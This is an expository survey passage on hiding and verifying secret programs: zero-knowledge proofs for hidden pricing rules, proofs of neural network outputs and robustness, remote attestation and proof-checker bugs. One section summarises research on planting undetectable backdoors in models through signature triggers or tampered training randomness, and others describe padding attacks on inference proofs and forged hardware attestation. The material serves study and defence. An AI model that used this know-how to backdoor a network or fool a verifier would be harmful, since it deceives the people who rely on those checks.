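3. The seller announces the outcome and proves that it is correct.

The four published numbers reveal nothing about the price, because each is a power of both 2 and 3 modulo 23. For example, 2¹⁰ and 3⁴ both leave a remainder of 12 when divided by 23. With numbers of realistic size, the seller can't find the second exponent and use it to change the price, because that would require solving the discrete logarithm problem.

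If the buyer reports 13, the seller reveals the price and the four exponents. The buyer recalculates the powers, sees that they match the published numbers, and buys the item for 11.

If the buyer reports 9, there is no sale, and the seller has to prove that the price is at least 10 without revealing it. In binary, 10 is 1010. A four-bit number is at least 1010 exactly when its first bit is 1 and its second or third bit is also 1. The seller therefore proves two things:

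- it knows an exponent that turns 3 into 12, the first published number;
- it knows an exponent that turns 3 into 13 or 9, the second and third published numbers.

The second proof must not reveal which exponent the seller knows. The seller runs the identification protocol from the previous section for both numbers at once, with a separate challenge for each. The buyer sends one random challenge, and the seller's two challenges must add up to it. The seller can therefore choose one challenge in advance and fake that half of the proof, and the buyer cannot tell which half is fake. The buyer's challenge then determines the other one, which the seller can answer only by knowing the corresponding exponent.

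| Buyer's report | Outcome | What the buyer learns about the price | What this implies about the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | none yet | nothing | nothing |
| 9 | no sale | it is between 10 and 15 | it is at least 3 |
| 13 | sale at 11 | it is 11 | it is between 5 and 7 |

After a sale, the buyer knows as much about the cost as if the seller had published the price. Hiding a single price therefore protects the seller only against people who do not buy.

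### Keeping the price secret after a sale

Other mechanisms can hide more. Suppose the seller offers two items at hidden prices of 11 and 6. The buyer values them at 13 and 7 and wants only one. The first item gives the buyer a gain of 2 and the second a gain of 1, so the buyer gets the first. The seller reveals the price of 11 and proves only that the second item's price is at least 5, because at any lower price the buyer would have preferred that item.

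With several buyers, the seller can commit to a hidden minimum price of 11 and hold a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the two highest bids are 14 and 12, the winner pays 12, and the seller proves that the minimum is at most 12. If they are 13 and 9, the winner pays the minimum of 11, so the seller has to reveal it.

A seller can even hide the price from the person who pays it. Instead of charging 11, the mechanism charges 16 with probability 11/16 and nothing otherwise, so the average payment is still 11. To prevent cheating, the seller first commits to a random number from 0 to 15, and the buyer then replies with their own. They combine the numbers by writing a 1 wherever the binary digits differ and a 0 elsewhere. For example, 6 (0110) and 12 (1100) give 10 (1010). The result is random as long as one of them chose at random. The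 seller keeps the result secret but proves in zero knowledge whether it is below the price. Here 10 is below 11, so the buyer pays 16. A buyer who values the item at 13 would lose 3, because the mechanism is individually rational only on average.

### The four requirements

To define what a protocol of this kind must achieve for any mechanism, Canetti and colleagues set two limits. B is the largest number of computing steps that a cheating seller or a curious buyer can carry out, and ε is a small probability. P stands for the property that the mechanism is individually rational and incentive compatible. The protocol must meet four requirements:

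- Implementing. If the seller follows the protocol with a mechanism A and a valid proof that A has property P, the buyer's checks always pass and the outcome is always the one A produces.
- Committing. For every strategy that a seller can carry out in B steps, there must be a mechanism A with property P that is already settled when the seller sends the commitment. Whatever the buyers report, the probability that the checks pass and the announced outcome differs from A's is at most ε.
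- Hiding. Take two mechanisms with property P and any program that tries in B steps to tell them apart from the seller's messages. Its probability of answering "this is the first mechanism" may differ by at most ε between the two. This must hold for the commitment message and, if both mechanisms give the same outcome for the reported types, for the whole run. A buyer who sees one run of each in random order can therefore guess which is which with a probability of at most 1/2 + ε.
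- Computationally unobtrusive. For honest participants, the work must be nearly the same as with a published mechanism. It may grow by factors that are logarithmic in the length of the description and proof or in the running time, and by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of B or 1/ε.

If ε is one in a million, the buyer's chance of guessing correctly is at most 50.0001%. The difficulty is hiding the mechanism while also committing to it. Publishing the mechanism meets every requirement except hiding, and sending a meaningless message hides everything but commits the seller to nothing.

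The committing requirement is that, if the checks pass, the outcome is almost certainly the one that some rule with property P, fixed before the buyers reported, would have produced. It does not assume that a dishonest seller has written down any rule.

### The existence theorem and its assumptions

Canetti and colleagues prove that protocols meeting all four requirements exist for every B and ε and for mechanisms of any form. For example, a school-matching authority could hide which of several well-known matching methods it uses. The commitment message contains a cryptographic commitment to a description of A and a zero-knowledge proof that A has property P. After the buyers report, the seller announces the outcome and gives a zero-knowledge proof that A produces it.

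The theorem assumes that certain mathematical problems are infeasible to solve. The RSA assumption, which underlies widely used encryption, is enough, and so is the assumption that a problem called learning with errors is hard. Canetti and colleagues show that anyone who could break the protocol could use the same method to solve the underlying problem.

The simple pricing examples rely instead on the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could probably solve. A seller with such a computer could change the price after committing to it, but a buyer with one still could not read the price, because each published number could stand for either a 0 or a 1.

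The protocol also needs random numbers that neither side controls. If the seller could choose the two numbers (2 and 3 in the example), it could pick a pair for which it knew how to write one as a power of the other. It could then open each committed bit as either 0 or 1.

In the general protocol the buyer only reports a type, as with a published mechanism, so the cryptography adds no new opportunities for strategic behaviour. Canetti and colleagues say their pricing examples need so little computation that they could run on a smartwatch. For the general protocol, they prove how the amount of computation grows but do not report running times.

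### Proving incentive compatibility for a rule nobody sees

Any fixed price is incentive compatible, so the seller in the first example has nothing to prove before the buyer reports. Canetti and colleagues also give an example where a proof is necessary. The seller commits to a price s₁ for a half chance at the item and s₂ for the other half. The buyer reports a value v.

- If v/2 is below s₁, the buyer gets nothing and pays nothing.
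- Otherwise, if v/2 is below s₂, the buyer gets a half chance and pays s₁.
- Otherwise, the buyer gets the item for certain and pays s₁ + s₂.

This rule is incentive compatible exactly when s₁ ≤ s₂. Suppose s₁ is 6 and s₂ is 4. A buyer who values the item at 11 and reports this honestly gets nothing, because half of 11 is less than 6. If the same buyer claims a value of 12, they get the item for 10 and gain 1. If s₁ is 4 and s₂ is 6, the honest buyer pays 4 for a half chance at the item and gains 1.5 on average, but would gain only 1 by claiming 12.

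The seller therefore needs to prove only that s₁ ≤ s₂, and can do this bit by bit. A position may have a 1 in s₁ and a 0 in s₂ only if some position further left has a 0 in s₁ and a 1 in s₂. Prices of 4 (0100) and 6 (0110) satisfy this rule because no position has a 1 in the first price and a 0 in the second. The seller proves that every position satisfies the rule without revealing any of the bits. If the buyer later gets the item for certain, the seller also proves that the two hidden prices add up to 10, by committing to the carried digits and proving that each step of the addition is correct.

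For an arbitrary mechanism, there may be no such simple test. The seller then writes a formal proof that A has property P, for instance in the proof assistant Lean. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the seller knows a valid formal proof about the committed mechanism. The formal proof stays secret, and the buyer learns only upper limits on its length and on the mechanism's description length and running time.

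The seller also has to prove that A produces an outcome within the time limit for every possible list of reports. This prevents the trick that works in zero-knowledge model checking, where a supplier can commit to a program that has no runs. Because the seller proves each outcome against the commitment, the buyer knows that the announced result is the one the committed program produces, whatever software the seller actually used.

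The proof doesn't show whether the deal is a good one. A rule that never sells anything is also individually rational and incentive compatible. A buyer choosing between two sellers therefore needs to know more, and Canetti and colleagues leave this problem open. They also allow sellers to prove other properties, including compliance with a law, if the law's requirements can be stated precisely. They mention claims in an antitrust lawsuit that Google adjusted the minimum prices in its advertising auctions. A proof could help a regulator check compliance with a precise rule about such prices, but not judge whether a seller followed the spirit of the law.

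The method also works for contracts. Suppose an employer proves that a hidden contract pays the worker a fixed share of revenue after costs, and that the worker benefits from making an effort. If revenue is 100 and the wage is 18, the share could be 20% with costs of 10, or 30% with costs of 40, and the worker cannot tell which.

### Machine-checked proofs for public mechanisms

Publishing a mechanism does not guarantee that people trust it. Officials told parents in Denver and New Orleans that they should rank schools in their true order of preference, but few parents believed it. In a matching system for psychology students in Israel, nearly 20% of applicants clearly misrepresented their preferences, although lying could not help them. In *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*, Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2015) cite both cases and propose that designers publish a formal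 proof of incentive compatibility, which participants can check automatically without understanding it. *Higher-Order Approximate Relational Refinement Types for Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy* (2014) had already proposed automatic checks as an alternative to simplifying the mechanism.

Barthe and colleagues write the mechanism and a player's payoff as a program and compare two runs of it. The player is honest in the first run and may lie in the second, and the proof has to show that the honest payoff is at least as high. Their tool reduces this claim to logical conditions and proves most of them automatically. They proved the rest by hand with proof assistants.

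Their main example is a method that turns any algorithm for choosing outcomes into a mechanism where honesty pays on average, provided that the other players' types follow a known distribution. The method replaces each player's report with a substitute type before it runs the algorithm:

1. It draws a number of substitute types at random from the known distribution.
2. It also draws some imaginary competitors from that distribution, one fewer than the substitutes, and places the real player at random among them.
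3. It holds an auction that gives each competitor one substitute. A substitute's value to a competitor is the average benefit of reporting that substitute to the algorithm.
4. It passes the real player's substitute to the algorithm and charges the player the auction price.

Honesty is the best strategy in this auction. The substitutes have the same distribution as the original types, so the averages in step 3 are correct. Honesty is therefore also the best strategy in the mechanism as a whole. This proof covers every algorithm used with this method.

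Barthe and colleagues need access to the mechanism's code. They contrast this with earlier work by Mu'alem, who tests a hidden rule by trying many reports. Such tests can only show that honesty is the best strategy in most cases, while a formal proof covers every case.

Canetti and colleagues cite this work as an example of the formal proofs a seller could use for a hidden mechanism. The buyer would then rely on a zero-knowledge proof that the seller has such a proof. Hiding the rule doesn't necessarily make participants less honest. Canetti and colleagues also cite an experiment by Guillen and Hakimov in which people reported more truthfully when told only that lying could not help them than when also given a description of the mechanism.

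### What repeated sales give away

Auction outcomes can reveal a lot about a hidden price, even if the proofs reveal nothing else. Suppose the seller uses the same hidden minimum price of 11 for several public auctions. If an auction fails with a highest bid of 10, everyone learns that the minimum is at least 11. If a later winner pays a second-highest bid of 12, everyone learns that the minimum is either 11 or 12.

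Random payments also hide the price less well as sales accumulate. If a buyer pays either 16 or nothing in every sale, the share of sales with a payment approaches 11/16. After about 850 sales, this share is enough to estimate the price to within 0.5 with 95% confidence.

A new commitment for each sale helps only if the price changes too. If the seller always calculates the price from the same cost, each outcome reveals more about that cost. An extension of the protocol lets the seller publish less by telling each buyer only their own result, but buyers can still share their results with each other.

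Repeated sales also affect the buyer, because the basic protocol hides the seller's rule but not the buyer's report. A buyer who honestly reports a value of 13 gains 2 in the first sale, but the seller can then set the next price at 13. The buyer may therefore do better by reporting a lower value, even though the mechanism is incentive compatible for a single sale. Moldovanu and Tietzel note that Vieweg had the same incentive to bid low, but that the incentive was weak because Goethe kept changing publishers.

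### When a check fails

If the commitment message fails the buyer's check, the buyer can leave without having disclosed anything, but by the time an announced outcome fails, the buyer has already reported a value. Suppose a seller who committed to a price of 11 receives a report of 13 and announces a price of 13. The seller cannot open the commitment to 13, so the buyer detects the fraud, but the seller now knows what the buyer is willing to pay.

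The protocol does not punish the seller or compensate the buyer. Canetti and colleagues assume that a violation becomes publicly known and that someone can then punish it, as with a seller who breaks a published rule. Buyers can protect themselves further by agreeing on terms before they report:

- The buyer pays nothing until the proof of the outcome passes.
- A missing or late proof counts as a failed one. Otherwise, a seller who regrets the price could avoid the sale by not answering.
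- The seller forfeits a deposit if the proof fails.

To enforce these terms, the buyer must convince a court or another third party that the seller's proof failed. In the general protocol, the seller announces every message publicly, so anyone can repeat the check. In the interactive version of the pricing example, the buyer could invent the record of the exchange, so both sides should sign their messages.

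## When the hidden program is a neural network

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through many layers. Each layer multiplies the list by tables of numbers called weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The weights and the arrangement of the layers (the architecture) determine everything the network does, so a supplier who publishes the architecture and commits to the weights has fixed all of program A.

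But the weights do not come with a model M. The supplier of the document viewer could draw a diagram with four states because a programmer had designed the viewer that way. Training adjusts up to billions of weights until the outputs are good enough, and nobody has to understand how the result works. Verification tools normally need the weights themselves, but privacy rules and intellectual property increasingly restrict access to them, as Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*.

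The property P often lacks a formal statement as well. "The label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1%" can be stated formally, but "The chatbot gives honest medical advice" cannot, because nobody can specify which texts belong in B(P). A supplier could have a second network grade the replies and define P as a passing grade, but a proof of P would then show that the advice is honest only if the grader judges honesty reliably.

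A supplier can keep a neural network's weights secret and still prove some claims about its individual outputs, its test scores, its behaviour close to one input, and its training process.

### Where an output came from

The supplier proves that the committed weights produced a certain output by proving every step of the calculation. This is feasible because checking a multiplication of two tables takes much less work than doing it. Suppose the supplier claims that the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), times the table with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, multiplies the first column of the second table by 1 and the second column by 10, and adds across each row, which gives 5 + 60 = 65 and 7 + 80 = 87. Multiplying the first table by these gives 239 and 543. Doing the same to the columns of the claimed result gives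 19 + 220 = 239 and 43 + 500 = 543, which matches. If an entry in the claimed result were wrong, the two pairs of numbers would almost always differ.

For tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the usual method takes a billion multiplications, while this test takes three million. The proof systems apply a refinement of the same idea to committed tables. For the nonlinear functions, the supplier proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

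The largest network in the table below is Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token (a word or part of a word). The AI company Anthropic tested its prototype FlashProve on this model, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports the results. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved outputs of a smaller model with longer texts. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, worked with much smaller models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives measurements for an older system, zkLLM.

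| System | Network | Proving time | Checking time | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens | 17 s | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 19 s | no |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1 min per 86 tokens | 1 to 3.7 s | yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion weights | 388 s | 2.4 s | yes |

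FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, but it is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and hides the weights but not the architecture. By default, each proof covers only one token, the most likely continuation of a given text. Sable covers whole replies, including random choices between tokens, but its proofs leak information. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

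All four systems prove facts about an integer version of the network, whereas servers normally use floating-point numbers and round as they go, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In BF16, a common format with eight significant binary digits, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. The order can change with the number of requests a server handles at once, and a tiny difference can change the next token and everything after it. Solberg found that Sable's integer version picked the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. A proof about the integer version is evidence about a service only if the supplier serves that version.

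*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes keeping the floating-point network and proving only a random sample of its steps, each to within a rounding tolerance. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. For σ = 0.5 and k = 105, this is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a supplier who secretly makes 2⁶⁴ attempts has almost no chance of success. For σ = 0.1, reaching the same probability takes 691 samples. The default σ is 0.5, so a supplier can skip just under half of the work and still pass every time.

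A valid proof that certain weights produced an output also doesn't show how much of the network does anything useful. Each layer of a typical language model adds a correction to its input. If the weights that produce the correction are all zero, the layer passes its input on unchanged. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) show in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a supplier can pad a small network in ways like this, advertise it as a large one, and give valid proofs for every output using only the computation needed to run the small one. The supplier doesn't have to break the cryptography to do this.

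### Test scores

A supplier can prove a test score by proving the network's output for every question. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes a system that bundles such proofs, for networks from small perceptrons to medium-sized transformers. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU would take about 2.6 hours to prove a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with 1,024 tokens each. Checking each proof would take one processor thread 21 seconds, so 24 threads checking separate proofs could finish in about 15 minutes if they did not slow each other down.

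A proof of a network's outputs or score only certifies a test result. It prevents the supplier from taking the test with a better network than the one it committed to, but it reveals no more about untested inputs than an ordinary test does. If the network answers all 1,000 test questions correctly, then by the rule of three its error rate on questions drawn in the same way is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The supplier must commit to the weights before it learns the questions, or it could train the network on the answers.

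### Behaviour close to one input

A robustness bound covers every input in a region, including untested ones. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that can prove that a secret network gives the same label to every image that differs from a public image by at most ε in each pixel.

For example, suppose a network takes one input x between 0.5 and 1.5, computes h = max(0, x − 1), and outputs the wrong label if D = 2h − x is above 0. A crude method uses only the ranges of h and x. Since h is at most 0.5 and x is at least 0.5, D is at most 0.5, which does not rule out the wrong label. A better method replaces h with the line (x − 1)/2 + 1/4, which equals h at both ends of the range and lies above it in between. This gives D ≤ (x − 1) + 1/2 − x = −1/2, so the network never outputs the wrong label for inputs in this range.

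An algorithm called CROWN goes through the network layer by layer and finds lines that bound each neuron's activation function from above and below. The supplier runs CROWN privately, commits to the weights and the lines, and proves that each bound follows from the earlier ones. The function max(0, z) bends only upwards, so the proof can confirm that a line stays on or above it across a range by checking the two ends. For S-shaped functions, the proof also checks the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line.

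The largest networks in the tests recognise handwritten digits and have 2.9 million weights. On a single processor core, proving took 226 seconds and checking took 9.6 seconds for a network with the function max(0, z). With an S-shaped function, proving took 334 seconds and checking took 14. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier system that certifies that a secret network is fair, meaning that characteristics such as race and gender do not affect its decision about a person. According to Zhong and colleagues, that system supports only about 100 weights, because its proving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

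These bounds are proofs rather than certified tests, but each one covers only the neighbourhood of one input. Proving robustness for 1,000 images of digits would take one core about 63 hours. A robust network can still give the same wrong answer throughout a neighbourhood, and CROWN sometimes fails to prove robustness for networks that are robust. The published prototype uses versions of the protocols that are not zero-knowledge, although Zhong and colleagues expect the full versions to take only slightly longer. They have not proved that the bounds carry over from the integer version to the floating-point network. Azkaban, a system from the same period, ensures that rounding cannot invalidate its bounds, but it is slower and its proofs are larger.

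Llama 4 Maverick has about 140,000 times as many weights as the largest network in these tests. PANDA's proving time grows with the cube of the number of neurons per layer, so doubling the width of every layer makes proving take about eight times as long.

### How training produced the weights

A supplier may want to prove that it followed an agreed training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that such proofs long seemed impractical for large networks. *VeriLoRA* (2025) gives times for fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller number of new ones. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving took 122 to 249 seconds and checking took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. The cryptographic commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds.

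Proving a full training run is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 41 to 59 seconds to prove one pass of 512 tokens through a model with one to two billion weights. At that speed, proving these passes one after another for a trillion-token training run would take more than 2,500 years, even without proving the steps that update the weights. Some systems therefore prove only randomly chosen training steps.

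These proofs are about how the network was trained. That may be enough for a regulator that forbids certain training data, but a network trained by an approved procedure can still behave badly.

### Short proofs from an account of the mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to obtain something closer to a small model. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to work out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. Gross and colleagues used descriptions of these algorithms to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small networks that find the largest of K numbers. The networks have one layer and use only attention, an operation that sets how much weight each part of the input gets.

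To see how understanding the mechanism shortens a proof, suppose K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, but it is long and uses no understanding of how the network works.

Suppose someone has worked out that the network gives each number a score that rises with the number, and outputs the number with the most attention. A number with score s gets attention in proportion to eˢ. If each score is at least 3 higher than the one before, the largest number gets at least e³/(e³ + 3), or 87%, of the attention. If a check of the 64 × 64 table that connects numbers with outputs shows that 85% is always enough to produce the right output, the network is right on every input. This proof takes about 4,200 comparisons instead of nearly 17 million runs of the network.

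If the score of 40 is only 0.5 higher than the score of 39, this argument fails for inputs that contain 39 and have 40 as their largest number. There are 19,202 such inputs, so the short proof guarantees an accuracy of only 99.89%, even if the network gets all of them right. Running the network on these inputs would make the proof longer but might raise the bound to 100%.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, small deviations that the account does not explain. A proof has to allow for the worst case. A thousand errors of up to 0.01 can total 10, although with random signs they would typically total about 0.3. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of the typical case. That may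 be reasonable if the supplier is honest, but a dishonest supplier could choose weights whose errors all have the same sign.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two follow-up studies. In one, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that had learned to combine any two of the 120 permutations of five objects. Their proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. It took about a third as long as trying all 14,400 possible inputs, which is a modest saving on such a small problem.

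The method needs the weights, but the supplier has them and could do the analysis privately, then commit to the weights and prove in zero knowledge that a sound checking procedure, applied to them, produces the claimed bound. PANDA already does this with CROWN. Short proofs would be especially valuable here, because on the larger networks PANDA takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as CROWN alone. Publishing the procedure would reveal how the network works, but if the supplier kept it secret, it would also have to prove that the procedure is sound. Finding a short proof for a large network at all is the harder problem.

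### Backdoors that testing and inspection miss

Even a very good accuracy bound allows some wrong answers. In the example with four numbers, 99.99% accuracy allows 1,677 of them, and a dishonest supplier could choose which inputs get them. A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets anyone who knows a secret make the network give a particular output.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a malicious supplier can add a backdoor to any network that no feasible amount of testing can detect. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can check. The altered network gives the output the attacker wants if part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and otherwise behaves like the original. In a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image,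 the attacker could hide a 512-bit signature in the lowest bits of the 784 pixels, where nobody would see it. Even cleverly chosen tests would fail, because finding an input on which the two networks differ without the key would mean forging a signature.

Someone who read the weights might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from such a reader, for two training methods that use random numbers. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret. An inspector could tell the distributions apart only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. One construction relies on the difficulty of lattice problems, and the other on the difficulty of finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

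These results show only that some backdoors are undetectable if the assumptions hold. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that attackers who only add bad examples to the training data do not get the same protection from detection.

A user can sometimes avoid a backdoor without finding it, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues discussed in a 2025 study. The simplest case is a network that is supposed to compute a linear function, for which f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). The user picks a random r, enters x + r and r instead of x, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each input on its own is random, so neither is likely to contain the trigger. Most tasks lack the structure this method needs.

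Proofs about the committed weights can also rule out some backdoors that nobody could find. If a robustness proof covers every image within ε of a given one, no trigger of that size can change the given image's label. However, such proofs cannot be routinely available for the two training methods above. If an efficient tool could certify the honest networks, its failures would reveal the backdoored ones, contradicting the result that nobody can tell the two apart.

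For these two methods, a proof of training can help instead. The supplier and the checker generate the random numbers together, as the seller and the buyer did for the random payment, and the supplier proves that the training used them. The supplier then cannot plant a secret in those numbers, although it could still tamper with the training data.

A supplier that must prove each output can still include a backdoor, but only in the committed weights. The supplier cannot serve a clean network to evaluators and a different one to selected customers, or alter a reply after the network has produced it. If someone later discovers a trigger, a proof of the resulting output shows that the backdoor was in the committed network.

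## What the checker still has to trust

An accepted check can mislead the checker in three ways. The supplier may run a different program from the one in the proof, the checking software may accept a proof of a false claim, or the property may hold but not give the checker what it wanted. A mismatch between two files is easy to notice, but a forged proof can look exactly like a genuine one, and a badly chosen property may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

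### Hashes and reproducible builds

A zero-knowledge proof about a committed document viewer remains valid even if the supplier runs a different viewer, so the checker needs separate evidence that the supplier is running the committed one.

If the checker has a copy of the program, a hash provides most of this evidence. The cryptographic hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit value, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same value. An auditor can examine the viewer and publish its hash, and users can then check that the file they downloaded has the same hash.

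Auditors usually read source code, but users run a binary. Compiling the same source twice often produces different files, because the tools record details such as the time, the folder name or the order in which the disk listed the files. In a reproducible build, the developers fix the compiler version and all such details, so that anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file. If the supplier has added code to the binary, its hash will not match the hash of the file the auditor compiled.

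A supplier with a secret program can show the source to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement and give everyone else the hash. The others then have to trust the auditor's competence and independence, as well as the compiler. Ken Thompson described in 1984 how a compiler could add a backdoor to programs and add the same trick to new versions of itself, without a trace in any source code. Two people who use the same corrupted compiler get matching hashes, so comparing hashes would not reveal the backdoor.

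Unlike a commitment, a plain hash includes no random number, so if everyone knows the rest of the program, the hash can reveal a secret setting that has few possible values.

### Remote attestation

A checker who deals with a distant server cannot see which file the server is running. Remote attestation addresses this with special hardware. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how it works on AMD's server chips, which contain a small separate processor with its own keys. In outline:

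1. The checker sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
2. The separate processor hashes the memory contents with which a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) starts. This hash is the measurement.
3. It signs a report containing the measurement and the random number. The signing key derives from fuses that AMD set during manufacturing.
4. The checker verifies the signature with AMD's certificates and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

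The chip also encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the host's software cannot read it or change it without being detected. A supplier can therefore keep a program secret while running it on someone else's computer.

Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". A virtual machine with a backdoor still has a measurement and a report with a valid signature. The measurement also covers only the starting state, so it stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug and changes how the machine behaves. Attestation can therefore replace the auditor's comparison of files, but the checker still needs a proof about what the program does.

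When the program is secret, the checker does not know which measurement to expect. A public loader could solve this, because the checker can read the loader's source and build it to obtain the expected measurement. The supplier sends the loader the secret program and the random number used in the commitment. The loader recomputes the commitment, has it included in the signed report, and runs the program. The checker can then compare the commitment in the report with the one in the zero-knowledge proof.

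This works directly only if the supplier committed to the code that the loader runs. In zero-knowledge model checking, the supplier commits to a set of steps or a list of guarded commands, so the loader would have to run that description as it is. If the supplier first translates it into ordinary machine code, the checker also has to trust the translation.

### What attestation assumes

The checker has to trust AMD's manufacturing, its handling of the root keys and its firmware. It also has to trust whoever hosts the machine not to tamper with the hardware, even though the design treats the host's software as hostile. According to Asad and colleagues, the design does not guarantee, among other things, that the program keeps running or that its timing reveals nothing.

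Researchers showed in 2025 that the assumption about hardware matters in practice. In two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, they extracted secrets from the protected area by placing a device between a machine's memory modules and their sockets. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces both attacks to the way the chips encrypt memory, which is always the same for the same data at the same address. Fixing this requires new hardware. Intel once had a design that varied the encryption with every write, but stopped making it, partly because of its performance.

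An attacker with stolen keys can forge reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how the TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel report that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level despite its nonsensical measurements. A checker who compared the measurements with the expected values would have rejected that report, but a forger can insert the expected values just as easily. The paper also notes that Intel and AMD both consider such attacks outside the scope of their protection.

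*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack on AMD's first chips of this kind that extracts the root secret behind their signing keys without physical access. AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key so that a report proves the firmware is current, but anyone with the root secret can forge that proof too.

If a supplier starts the wrong program on intact hardware, the measurement does not match and the checker notices immediately. If someone forges a report with a stolen key, the checker finds out only if the theft is discovered and the manufacturer revokes the key.

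It therefore matters who has physical access to the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that attestation reports don't show where the machine is. If the supplier keeps the machine in its own building, the checker has to trust the supplier not to tamper with it, even though attestation was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

Sakurai proposes a way to show who manages a machine. An organisation such as a cloud provider signs a certificate for the unique number of each chip it manages. The checker takes about five milliseconds to compare the number in the certificate with the one in the attestation report. A report forged with a key from the attacker's own machine fails, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a different chip. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, but Sakurai's also covers AMD's and Arm's.

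The checker then has to trust the organisation's physical security and its purchasing. If someone uses software to extract the keys from one of the organisation's own chips, forged reports will pass until the organisation revokes the certificate. A supplier and a checker who do not trust the security of each other's buildings can still gain a lot by using a third party's building.

### Proving each run

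Without trusted hardware, the supplier can prove every output separately, as in the earlier cases of the hidden pricing rule and the neural networks. For ordinary programs, it can use a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), as described in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026). The zkVM runs the program and records the processor's state after every instruction. A fixed set of equations describes a correct record. The supplier proves that its record satisfies all the equations, and the checker verifies the proof in milliseconds without seeing the record.

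The checker does not have to trust the machine or its owner. The checker must require a proof for every run, but a missing proof is easy to notice. If the program uses random numbers, the checker and the owner must also fix them jointly. Otherwise, the owner can run the program repeatedly and present the result they like best.

An execution proof shows that a particular program produced an output, but it does not show what else the supplier did with the input. Suppose the viewer runs on the supplier's server. The supplier can prove that the committed viewer turned a private letter into the page on the user's screen, and still give the letter to a second program that sends it to a competitor. The proof is valid because the record covers only the viewer. Attestation is more useful here because the user can encrypt the letter so that only the attested virtual machine can read it. An execution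 proof is enough for a property that concerns only the output, such as "the price follows the committed rule".

### Bugs in proof checkers

Anyone who relies on a machine-checked proof has to trust the software that checked it. Modern proof assistants pass every finished proof to a small program called the kernel, which confirms each step. Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, to look for bugs in proof assistants, and found seven soundness errors in Rocq (formerly called Coq). Each could make Rocq accept an invalid proof of a false theorem.

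A dishonest supplier needs only one such error to cheat. If the error lets the supplier prove a contradiction, it can also prove that its program has property P, whatever the program does, because every statement follows from a contradiction in the logic of these systems. An honest supplier is unlikely to run into the error by accident. Most mathematicians who use a proof assistant want to catch their own mistakes, and kernels have been reliable enough for that, but a checker needs stronger assurance when the supplier has a motive to cheat.

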